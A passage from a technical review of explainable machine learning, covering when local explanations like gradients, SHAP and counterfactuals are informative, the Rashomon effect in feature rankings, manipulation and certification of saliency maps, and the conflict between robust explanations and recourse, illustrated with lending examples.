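| Explanation | Informative for | Uninformative for |
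|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Linear functions; functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate | All differentiable functions; linear functions with tiny wiggles |
| SHAP | Trees of limited depth | Trees of unlimited depth; sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of limited depth | Trees of unlimited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | Trees of any depth | – |
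| Any counterfactual | Trees of limited depth | Trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions |
| Nearest counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | – |

The negative results for gradients hold because we can take any function that fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around $x_0$ to give it the required slope there, without changing its value at any of the $n$ inputs. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't prevent this. We must also limit how fast the slope changes, so that the slope at $x_0$ is informative about nearby inputs.

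Although SHAP runs the model on inputs from the whole reference population, its scores at $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. If features are continuous, a random input almost never shares a value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can therefore fit all the random labels in regions small enough to exclude the inputs that share a value with $x_0$, and its other outputs can be set to produce the required scores.

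Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are informative because they guarantee the decision over a whole region. If the nearest counterfactual is at distance $r$, every input closer than $r$ gets the same decision as the applicant. The exact sufficient reasons described earlier are also informative, as long as a nonzero share of inputs match them. In practice, however, counterfactual programs usually search for a nearby input with a different decision and don't prove that it is the nearest. They then return only one more input and its decision, which is uninformative for the richer classes.

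### How much the recipient has to know

These results show that an explanation's usefulness depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. A gradient completely determines a model the recipient knows to be linear, but is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable. Too much prior knowledge also makes the explanation useless, because a recipient who already knows the slope learns nothing from the gradient.

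The provider can also supply the missing knowledge as part of the explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proposes adding a robustness guarantee, which it calls local stability, that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of $x_0$. Gradients alone are not informative for functions with limited slopes, but they become informative with this guarantee. However, an attribution method can't in general be both robust and useful for recourse.

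The paper concludes that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing, regulation and high-risk uses unless the developer can assert that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. One objection is that a local explanation is meant to give the reason for one decision, not to help anyone reconstruct the model. The paper replies that every practical method probes the model on other inputs, so its explanations should carry some information about how the model behaves on those inputs. That is reasonable for an auditor, who wants to know how the model treats people in general. But an applicant who only wants to know what sets her apart from a reference applicant gets a correct answer from a Shapley value, even if it doesn't usefully narrow down how the model behaves on other inputs.

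However, "informative" is a weak requirement. Even a tiny reduction in complexity counts, and it need not help with the recipient's question. The proof that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth uses only the fact that the scores reveal the model's average output, which a lender could publish instead. Suppose one tree of depth two outputs 0 for incomes below 10,000, 2 up to 55,000 and 3 above that, while another of the same depth outputs 0, 2 and 1 over the same ranges. With zero income as the reference, an applicant earning 50,000 gets a score of 2 from each, yet a raise to 60,000 would increase her output under the first tree and reduce it under the second. If the reference is a whole population, adjusting the output for the lowest incomes makes the scores equal again. So Bilodeau and colleagues' problem can arise even in a class where SHAP is informative.

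It is also unclear how simple a real model has to be for its gradient to be informative. The paper cites highly accurate image classifiers with low curvature, meaning their slopes change slowly, so limiting curvature doesn't restrict a developer to toy models. But the framework only classifies a gradient as informative or not, so a gradient that counts as informative may still reveal very little about such a classifier.

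### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. If the applicant wants to know whether an income of 60,000 would raise her score, one query with that income and her other features unchanged is enough. To find out whether income matters anywhere within a distance $\delta$ of her own, she can try random incomes in that range and check whether any output differs from hers. A model that is flat in this range never produces a difference, so the specificity is 1. If each query has a probability $q$ of revealing a difference when there is one, the sensitivity after $n$ queries is

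$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

In the theorem, $q = 2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the scale of variation to detect and $L$ limits how steep the model can be. If $q$ is 0.4, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. By comparison, computing exact SHAP scores for ten features with 100 reference applicants takes about 100,000 runs of the model, because each of the 1,024 sets of features is run with each reference applicant.

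The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features tested together. For ten features that vary together, the corresponding probability is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives about 22,000 queries for a sensitivity of 90 per cent. Testing the ten features one at a time would take only 50 queries but would miss an effect that appears only when several of them change.

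Direct querying also requires prior knowledge, namely a limit $L$ on how steeply the model's output can change. Without one, the output could have a spike so narrow that any fixed number of random queries would probably miss it. A limit that holds for a large network may be too loose to be useful. But when a query reveals a difference, that finding is certain regardless of $L$, whereas a high attribution score proves nothing about nearby inputs without further assumptions.

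Querying a model directly, which mainly helps developers and outside examiners, is different from checking the explanations a lender provides. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor, or a group of users pooling their information, who can see decisions with their explanations and check whether they are consistent. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this requires and conclude that such auditing is hard. This adds to Bordt and colleagues' argument that examiners should test the model itself.

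## What happens to explanations when many models fit the data equally well?

Querying a model can show how it behaves near an applicant, but not whether another model that predicts equally well would behave the same way. A lender usually has many such models to choose from. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) quotes his definition, which refers to "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate.

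Breiman used the effect to criticize statisticians who treated a fitted model as a description of nature. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, find that both models passed the standard tests of fit, and reach different conclusions about how nature works. He acknowledged that others had noticed this before him.

Later researchers turned the effect into a precise object, the Rashomon set. Choose a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a measure of error $L$ and a margin $\varepsilon$. The set contains every model whose error is within the margin of the best:

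$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \leq \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) + \varepsilon \right\}.$$

For some classes of model, such as small decision trees, programs can now list all the models that fit the data equally well. This is impractical for neural networks, so researchers train many networks and keep those that fit well enough. Their sample includes only models that the training procedure can reach, so it may understate how much good models can differ.

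### Two records of one income

Suppose a lender has two records of each applicant's income, one from payslips ($x_1$) and one from a tax return ($x_2$), both measured in thousands of euros above or below the average. Each record equals the true income plus a small independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, or 100 euros. The lender wants to predict a repayment score that equals the true income plus unrelated influences with a variance of 1. If the model is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the weights add up to 1, its expected squared error is

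$$1 + 0.01\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

The table shows three such models and their marginal Shapley values for an applicant whose records are both 2,000 euros below average.

| Model | Weights | Expected squared error | Output | Payslip score | Tax-return score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.010 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.010 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.005 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

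With a margin of 0.005, all three models belong to the Rashomon set. They give this applicant the same output, but her low score is due entirely to her payslips under A and entirely to her tax return under B. Each list of scores is correct for its own model, unlike the earlier case, where different methods disagreed about one model. The explanations are faithful but not stable, because they differ between equally good models.

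In this example, a coarser explanation would be stable. The two scores add up to −2 under every model, so a lender who treated both records as a single "income" feature would give the applicant the same explanation whichever model it used. Using conditional Shapley values also helps. Each record predicts the other almost exactly, so both score about −1 under all three models. As before, the drawback is that a record gets credit even if the model does not use it.

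### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this kind of example into a theorem about rankings of features by importance. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
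- It is decisive if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (Their word is "complete", which had a different meaning in the previous section.)

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and decisive if two equally good models put some pair of features in opposite orders. To prove it, suppose model A puts payslips above the tax return and model B puts the tax return above payslips. A decisive ranking must choose one order, and a stable ranking must use that order for both models. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to B if it puts payslips first, and unfaithful to A if it puts the tax return first.

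The paper is a preprint, and its central theorem follows quickly from its definitions. If two models order a pair of features differently, no single decisive ranking can be faithful to both, because it would have to agree with both. Caraker and colleagues say the proof is deliberately simple. They also verified it with Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, but this only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often good models disagree about the order of features.

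Caraker and colleagues argue that such disagreement is inevitable when features are correlated. Their clearest argument is that if two features play exactly symmetrical roles in the data, swapping them in a good model produces an equally good model with the importance scores swapped. The payslip and the tax return are symmetrical in this sense, but most correlated features aren't. The paper's main illustration is a credit model using annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, in which retraining could change the top feature about half the time. The symmetry argument doesn't establish that rate, because the two features measure different things. If one predicts repayment better, most good models might rank it first.

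Accurate models can rank features differently even when the features are unrelated. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* describes an experiment in which five accurate models learned a simulated credit score computed from four independent features. The true average SHAP importance was 25 for credit utilisation and 24 for delinquencies, and two models reversed that order. All five correctly ranked credit inquiries first and length of history second. So small errors in fitting can swap features of nearly equal importance without changing the rest of the ranking.

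A ranking can also exaggerate how much two models disagree. Under the conditional version, A and B both give the two records scores of almost −1, but the payslip's score is slightly larger in magnitude than the other record's in A and slightly smaller in B. The rankings are therefore opposite and the theorem applies, although nobody reading the scores would see a conflict.

### Giving up one property

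Giving up stability means explaining each model with its own ranking, which may change when the lender retrains. For two symmetrical features, two independently trained models disagree about the order half the time. The gap between the features' scores depends on the training method. The lasso, a linear method that removes redundant features, tends to keep one of two correlated features and drop the other. In a random forest, the trees are trained separately and their choices even out, so the two features receive nearly equal importance once there are enough trees.

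Gradient boosting lies in between. It builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before, so a feature that is used first keeps an advantage. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised analysis, the first of two features with correlation $\rho$ is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the other, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations, however, boosted trees used the first feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth. They regard their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

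Giving up faithfulness means fixing one order in advance and using it for every model. For a symmetrical pair, that order is wrong for half of all models. A lender might still want this to keep its letters to applicants consistent, but some letters would give reasons that didn't apply.

Caraker and colleagues prefer to give up decisiveness and report a tie. Their method, DASH, trains many models and ranks features by their average SHAP importance across those models. In a test on artificial data with groups of correlated features, the order of two features in the same group flipped 16 to 19 per cent of the time with one model and 3 to 4 per cent with 25. Some pairs need many more models. On a breast-cancer dataset, the order of two measures of tumour size still flipped about 30 per cent of the time with 25 models.

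Averaging doesn't produce ties, however. If two features are equally important on average, their averages over any finite number of models will usually differ slightly, and which one is higher remains a coin toss. The fall in the flip rate therefore suggests that the features in the artificial test weren't exactly tied, perhaps because the data sample slightly favoured some of them. To report ties, an analyst needs a rule for declaring them. Caraker and colleagues treat two features as tied if the difference between their averages is less than 1.96 standard errors.

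Reporting a tie discards information about the individual model, but only information that retraining would probably change. This suits someone who wants to know which features matter in general, but not a developer debugging a particular model. Caraker and colleagues suggest that such a developer should use the single model's scores, with a warning that they are unstable.

### Gene panels at equal accuracy

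Even when a training method has only one best solution, the explanation can depend on the method's settings. In the income example, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights makes C the unique choice, but somebody has to decide how strong the penalty is. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows that this decision can change the explanation.

Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic-regression models with this penalty to tell tumour samples from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. The models combined 100 penalty strengths with 100 ways of dividing the patients into training and test sets, so models trained on the same division differed only in penalty strength. Bensmail then averaged each model's attributions over 200 test patients and listed the 50 genes with the largest scores.

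Accuracy averaged 98.4 per cent, and the strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. Their lists of genes differed much more. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and for weakly penalised models in none. CCK was among the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 2 divisions, and for weakly penalised models in 87. Some genes were in nearly every list under both kinds of penalty, so the choice of penalty changed only part of the explanation.

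The strongly penalised models were slightly more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions, so someone who cared about a fifth of a percentage point would have a reason to prefer them. Bensmail also found almost no sign that the differing genes belonged to different biological pathways, although the test could have missed small groups of genes. The choice of penalty would matter to a biologist who wanted a list of candidate genes, but it might not matter to one interested only in broad pathways.

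Genomics researchers often try a grid of settings and average the explanations, which resembles the remedy that Caraker and colleagues recommend. Bensmail simulated researchers who averaged explanations this way and reported the top 50 genes. On average, a reported list shared 41 genes with the closest single model's list. The closest model depended on where the researcher had centred the grid, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 lists made with a conventional grid, because few models in such a grid have a strong penalty.

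The averaged list can also fail to describe any of the models. Bensmail reconstructed a published method for finding disease markers and refitted it on 20 resamples of the original patients. The closest of the 20 models shared only 23 of its top 50 genes with the averaged list of 50, and no gene on the averaged list was in the top 50 of all 20 models. Averaging over more models chosen in the same way makes the list more repeatable, but it doesn't justify choosing them that way. Bensmail averaged scores with their signs, so positive and negative scores could cancel, whereas DASH averages their absolute sizes. The exact numbers might therefore differ under DASH, but its results would also depend on which models went into the average.

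### Randomness in training

Two models can also differ when every setting is the same, because training a neural network involves random choices. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of these: the network's initial weights, the order in which it sees the training examples, and which units are temporarily switched off during training (dropout). They trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying it while holding the other two fixed, and another 100 varying all three. They repeated this with several batch sizes on three tabular and two image datasets.

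They kept the networks whose test accuracy was within a set margin of the best, and varied that margin from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. To study explanations separately from predictions, they compared attributions only between networks that predicted the same class for the same input. They measured how much the networks' top features overlapped under each of four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients.

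Networks often reached the same prediction with different top features. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap, while changing the order of examples or the dropout pattern left the attributions more alike. On images, it mattered less which source of randomness was varied. Apicella and colleagues can't say why, because they used one type of network for tables and another for images.

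A larger Rashomon set didn't always mean more disagreement. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights produced fewer networks within the margin, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions and attributions. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

Apicella and colleagues warn that different attributions don't prove that two networks compute their answers by different mechanisms. But these results do show the limits of fixing the random seed, a common precaution. It lets the developer reproduce the same network and therefore the same explanation, but another seed would have been an equally good choice.

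### Explaining the whole set

An analyst can describe how a feature's importance varies across the Rashomon set instead of picking one model. Bensmail reviews several ways of doing this. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed reporting the feature's lowest and highest importance among all good models. In the income example, the weight on payslips can be anything from 0 to 1 if the margin is 0.005, so a good model could ignore the payslips or rely on them completely.

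The range depends heavily on the margin. If the margin is 0.02 instead, the weight on payslips can be anything from −0.5 to 1.5, so some models within the margin lower an applicant's score when her payslips show a higher income. These models are only about 2 per cent worse than the best, but few people would want to base an explanation on them. A range counts such extreme models equally with all the others.

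Donnelly and colleagues (2023) replaced the range with a distribution. Their method resamples the data many times, finds the good models for each resample, and records how important the feature is in each model. The distribution shows how common each possible level of importance is, and it accounts for the different Rashomon sets that different samples of data would produce. Bensmail reports that these estimates are stable in cases where those from single models aren't. But a distribution requires deciding how to count models. If a class contains thousands of trivial variants of model A and only a few of model B, counting every variant equally makes payslips look more important than the tax return.

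Laberge and colleagues (2023) kept only the statements that are true of every good model. Suppose the lender also uses savings, and savings contribute −3 to the applicant's output under every good model with a margin of 0.005. Neither income record ever contributes more than 2 in size, so the explanation can rank savings above both records, but it leaves the order of the two records open. This partial order is faithful to every model in the set and the same for all of them, but it gives up decisiveness, as Caraker and colleagues' theorem requires. Unlike an average, it can't include a statement that is false of a good model. However, a single exception among the good models is enough to remove a statement, so a generous margin may leave very little to report.

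### Choosing a simple model

Rudin sees the Rashomon effect as an opportunity. Rudin argues that if many different models are about equally accurate, some are likely to be simple, and the developer can use one of those instead of explaining a complicated one. This is a reply to Breiman, who believed accurate models generally had to be complicated.

The argument starts from noise: people with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. Noise makes complicated models perform worse on new data, so the developer moves to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good. Simple functions can often closely approximate complicated ones, so if the set of good models is large enough to include every model within some distance of a complicated one, it probably includes a simple one too. In Rudin's work on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes,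 complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, and engineers who could read the simpler model helped find problems in the data.

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, such as predicting who will repay a loan. Recognising a chair in a photograph isn't noisy, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and complicated neural networks have been far more successful there. Even for noisy problems, the argument holds only if simple functions approximate the complicated ones well enough, which a developer has to check for each dataset.

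A simple model makes the explanation easier to read and check, but not necessarily unique. Models A and B are equally simple, with one record each, but they explain the applicant's score differently. The lender can at least see that it is choosing between them and give a reason for its choice, such as that tax returns are harder to forge.

### Counterfactuals after retraining

The applicant may act on an explanation months after receiving it. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) gives the example of a refused customer who improves their finances to match a counterfactual, only to find that the bank has updated its model. Nearest counterfactuals are especially vulnerable because they lie close to the boundary between refusal and approval. If the original model approves applicants who earn at least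 30,000 euros and the retrained one requires 30,500, earning 30,000 is no longer enough.

Stępka and colleagues first ask the lender to specify which changes to the model it expects, such as a new random seed, different settings or slightly different training data. Together these define a distribution of possible future models. A counterfactual $x'$ is $\delta$-robust if a model $M'$ drawn from that distribution gives it the same decision as the current model $M$ with probability at least $\delta$:

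$$P\left(M'(x') = M(x')\right) \geq \delta.$$

BetaRCE checks this by training a sample of possible future models and counting how many still approve the changed application. It uses Bayesian statistics to allow for the small sample. If 20 out of 20 models approve, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that at least 91 per cent of all the possible models would. If only 19 approve, the 91 per cent figure falls to 82 per cent. When a counterfactual fails the check, BetaRCE moves it to a nearby point that passes. The lender can use the same sample of models for every applicant.

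Some earlier methods offered a different guarantee, covering every network whose weights stay within a certain distance of the current ones, but a lender can't easily promise that retraining will keep the weights that close. Stępka and colleagues note that these methods were also limited to neural networks, whereas theirs works with any type of model.

A more robust counterfactual usually requires a larger change from the applicant, because it lies further from the boundary. Telling her to earn 32,000 euros protects her against small changes to the model, but it may discourage her from applying at 30,500, which might have been enough. The guarantee also covers only the changes that the lender listed. If the bank decides to lend less during a recession, the 91 per cent figure no longer applies. A search that tests many points against the same 20 models may also find one that passes by luck,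 although Stępka and colleagues report that the promised probabilities held in their experiments. A lender could avoid these problems by promising to honour its counterfactuals for a fixed period, whatever its new model decides.

### Withholding an explanation

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding ordinary explanations when the model has too little relevant data. It distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when a lender has seen few applicants similar to the current one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcomes themselves, as when many similar applicants repaid and many others didn't.

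The procedure of Zhu and colleagues first measures epistemic uncertainty, for example by training several models and seeing how much their predictions differ. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the procedure withholds the explanation and reports that the model lacks data, which Zhu and colleagues consider informative. If it is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, the procedure gives the person a counterfactual, since similar applicants probably received the other outcome. If both are low, it gives feature scores, which should change less between similar inputs. In their experiments, where aleatoric uncertainty was high, counterfactuals were closer to the original input and feature scores were less robust.

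Withholding an explanation makes sense when someone wants to learn about the world from it, since a model's reasons are a poor guide where its predictions have little data behind them. It makes less sense when a lender has already used the model to refuse an applicant. The model still computed that decision from her features, and a sufficient reason for it exists however little data the model had. The lender should probably give her both the reason and a warning that it had little evidence about people like her.

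Measuring uncertainty about predictions also fails to reveal the problem in the income example. All three models predict −2 for the applicant, and both kinds of uncertainty could be low if the data include many people like her. The procedure would then give her feature scores, even though they depend entirely on which model the lender chose. Detecting this requires comparing the models' explanations as well as their predictions.

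### Does it matter to the person whom one model judged?

For some purposes, other models are irrelevant to a refused applicant because only one model judged her. Suppose the lender uses model A and the applicant's payslip record contains a mistake. Correcting it would change her score, but correcting her tax return would not. Averaging over many models would hide this difference by giving both records equal importance. A duty to explain the procedure actually applied to her, such as the one the Court of Justice described, also concerns the deployed model.

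But she may want to know whether the evidence about her justified the refusal, and a faithful account of model A can't show that. Suppose the lender approves anyone with an output of at least −1. An applicant whose payslips show −0.95 and whose tax return shows −1.10 is approved under A and refused under B and C. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) argues that such disagreement matters to the person concerned, because the outcome then depends on an arbitrary choice of model as well as on the evidence. The paper is about training a model jointly across organisations that keep their data private, but the argument applies to any lender with several equally good models.

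The lender has to use some model, so the arbitrariness doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, but it weakens any claim that the data required the refusal and gives the applicant a reason to ask for a human review. By contrast, all three models refuse the applicant with both records at −2, so the choice among them affects the reason she receives but gives her no argument against the refusal.

A lender can check whether equally good models give an applicant the same decision by training a sample of them and counting how many refuse her. Apicella and colleagues recommend treating people on whom such models disagree as uncertain cases, instead of giving them a single unqualified prediction or explanation. The applicant can't normally run this test herself because it requires the lender's training data.

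## What happens when a small change in the input changes the explanation?

Even when a lender uses only one model, two applicants with almost identical records can receive very different explanations. An explanation method is robust if it gives similar explanations for nearby inputs. Robustness is separate from stability across equally good models.

Write $\varphi(x)$ for the list of scores that a method gives the input $x$. The usual formal requirement, called a Lipschitz condition, is that there is a number $L$ such that

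$$\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every $x'$ within some distance $r$ of $x$. The explanation can then change at most $L$ times as much as the input does. A small $L$ isn't enough to make an explanation good, because a method that gives everybody the same scores satisfies the condition with $L = 0$.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by the higher of two income records, a payslip and a tax return, both in thousands of euros. Applicant A has records of (30.1, 30.0) and applicant B has (30.0, 30.1), so both score 30.1. If the explanation is the slope of the output with respect to each record, A's is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). The explanations are ten times as far apart as the applicants. If each applicant's two records differed by 10 euros instead of 100, the explanations would be a hundred times as far apart as the applicants. This ratio grows without limit as the difference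 shrinks, so no constant $L$ bounds it for every pair of applicants.

Instead of $L$, researchers often measure the largest change they can find. Sensitivity, for instance, is the greatest distance between $\varphi(x)$ and the explanation of any nearby training example that receives the same decision. Other researchers count how many of the top $k$ features stay the same. Low sensitivity and high overlap both indicate a more stable explanation.

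### Manipulated saliency maps

Attributions for images are often displayed as saliency maps, pictures in which the pixels with the highest scores are brightest. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that changes too small to see could rearrange these maps while the predicted label stayed the same. For 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly, they searched for small changes to the pixels that would alter the map as much as possible. In one example, they moved the highest scores from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still recognised the truck.

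Even random noise that changed each pixel by 8 brightness levels left, on average, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. But this measure exaggerates the visible change, because a bright patch that shifts by one pixel can lose much of its overlap with its original position. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the general shape of the maps largely intact, whereas their deliberate changes did not. Of the three attribution methods they attacked, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

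Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They could alter a photograph of a dog so that its explanation looked like that of a cat, or even spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated". Their program searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimised

$$\|\varphi(x') - \varphi_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2,$$

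where $\gamma$ sets how much weight to give to keeping the model's output the same. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. Every image kept its classification, and the output typically moved by only about 0.001.

The lender's rule shows why this is possible. All applicants with a score of 30.1 lie on an L-shaped line, with A and B on either side of its corner. The slope is perpendicular to the line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. Networks with ReLU units have many such corners. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that if the corners are rounded, the slope's direction changes between two inputs with the same output by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between them, measured along the surface of equal output. $C$ depends on the network's weights, and a smaller $\beta$ means rounder corners.

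### Defences and certificates

The proof suggests defending against manipulation by rounding the corners when computing the explanation. With $\beta = 1$, A's scores become 0.52 for the payslip and 0.48 for the tax return, and B's are the reverse. The explanations are now closer together than the applicants are. Dombrowski and colleagues found that rounding could recover the original map from a manipulated image, and that it made manipulation harder even for an attacker who knew about the defence. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy inputs, gave similar protection but took more computation.

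However, the smoothed scores describe a smoothed model. If A's tax return went up by 50 euros, her actual score wouldn't change at all, although the smoothed explanation gives the tax return almost half the credit. Those scores fairly summarize what happens when her records vary by a thousand euros or so, but they are wrong about smaller changes.

Other researchers have looked for guarantees, called certificates. Earlier certificates set a lower limit on a number for the whole image, such as the overlap between the top pixels before and after a change. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately. The method adds random noise to the image 100 times, computes the attribution each time, and records whether each pixel is in the top $K$ per cent. It labels a pixel "important" or "unimportant" only if the samples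 give enough confidence that the pixel would fall on that side more than 75 per cent of the time under such noise. Otherwise it abstains. A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the certified labels stay the same for every change to the image up to a fixed total size.

That size was 0.10 in the main experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this size spread evenly over the image would alter each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level. Changing every value by 8 levels, as in the earlier attacks, is more than 100 times larger. The guarantee covers only the smoothed map, and only the pixels on which the method doesn't abstain. For most slope-based explanation methods, it abstained on nearly all pixels when they scored the input image directly.

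Anani and colleagues also found methods that were robust because they ignored the image's content. The plain gradient, computed at one network's final layer, produced almost the same grid pattern every time, so most of its pixels could be certified. But when the researchers combined four photographs and asked for an explanation of one of them, the certified pixels fell in the right photograph no more often than they would by chance. Two other methods, RISE and LRP, were robust and also localised well.

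### Robustness and recourse

A person who wants recourse needs the explanation to point towards a change that would work. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2023) that this requirement can be incompatible with robustness.

They treat the scores as a direction in which to change the features, and assume the person can move at most a distance $\delta$. An attribution method is "recourse sensitive" if its scores point towards an input that satisfies the person whenever one is within reach. Formally, $\varphi(x) = \alpha(y - x)$ for some reachable, satisfactory $y$ and some $\alpha > 0$. This requirement is lenient because the scores can have any length and point towards any such $y$. If no such $y$ exists, the scores can be anything.

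The theorem is that for some continuous models, no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Continuity only forbids sudden jumps, which is a weaker requirement than the Lipschitz condition, so for these models no recourse sensitive method is Lipschitz either. The theorem assumes that what satisfies the person depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, that some change in output would satisfy them but an unchanged output would not, and that they can move along some line longer than $\delta$.

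The researchers illustrate the proof with a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person is sufficiently lighter or darker than the background. Let $x$ be the person's brightness minus the background's. Suppose the website accepts the picture if $x$ is at least 0.8 away from zero, and the user can change $x$ by at most 1.

| $x$ | Distance to −0.8 | Distance to 0.8 | Score must be |
|---|---|---|---|
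| −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | Negative |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Positive or negative |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | Positive |

A picture at 0.5 can only be accepted if it moves right, because −0.8 is out of reach, and a picture at −0.5 only if it moves left. A continuous score that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 must be zero somewhere in between. But recourse sensitivity rules out a score of zero there, because every picture in between can be changed enough to be accepted. So no continuous score can be recourse sensitive.

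Existing methods lack either continuity or advice that always works. If the model's output is $x^2$, SmoothGrad's score is $2x$, which is continuous but equals zero when the person and the background are equally bright. The score then doesn't show the user how to fix the picture, although either increasing or decreasing $x$ would work. The nearest counterfactual always gives advice that works, but it jumps from −0.8 to 0.8 as $x$ passes zero.

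The problem also arises in ordinary models. Suppose a lender approves anyone with enough income or enough savings, and applicants can change their finances by at most 1,000 euros, measured as straight-line distance across income and savings. Someone exactly 1,000 euros short on income and further short on savings must be told to raise her income. Someone in the reverse position must be told to raise her savings. An applicant exactly 1,000 euros short on both is arbitrarily close to people of each kind, so no continuous explanation can give all of them advice that works. Fokkema and colleagues expect similar conflicts for most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks.

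### Ways around the theorem

One response is to accept failures at rare inputs. If the set of approved inputs is fixed and any feature can change, the nearest counterfactual is discontinuous only at inputs where two or more approved inputs tie for nearest, and these inputs have zero total volume. Fokkema and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because, near every tie, some people could find someone almost identical to them who gets very different advice. In some models, everyone might be close to a tie.

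But these jumps may matter less than they seem to. Users at −0.01 and 0.01 get advice to move in opposite directions, but each needs to move 0.79, and following the other's advice would require 0.81. In general, the distances from two people to their nearest approved inputs can't differ by more than the distance between them, so similar people need changes of similar size even when their advice differs. This is less reassuring if distance is a poor measure of real difficulty, for example because darkening a background is easier than lightening it.

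Another response is to restrict the model. If the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, each person has only one nearest counterfactual, and it varies continuously with the person's features. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for decisions where the person can change any feature. Linear models meet this condition, as does a rule that requires both enough income and enough savings. But the website's rule and the lender's "either is enough" rule do not, and few developers would choose a model for this reason alone.

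The most promising response is to give people several explanations. A user between −0.2 and 0.2 could learn that both directions work, while users outside that range would learn of only one. Options would still appear and disappear suddenly at the ends of the range, but the advice would never reverse. Fokkema and colleagues offer this only as a preliminary idea. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a related method with a different purpose. That method returns a region of counterfactuals that remain valid under small perturbations, so a person need not hit one target exactly. Such approaches make explanations longer, and with many features the list of options could be enormous.

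Changing the features used in the explanation can also help. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected picture and doesn't change at zero, but the user still has to work out how to increase it.

### Counterfactuals that nobody can see

Small changes can also flip the decision itself. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the same optimisation problem can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactuals:

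$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{\text{des}}).$$

The first term keeps $x'$ close to the original input. The second pushes the model's output towards the desired value $y_{\text{des}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

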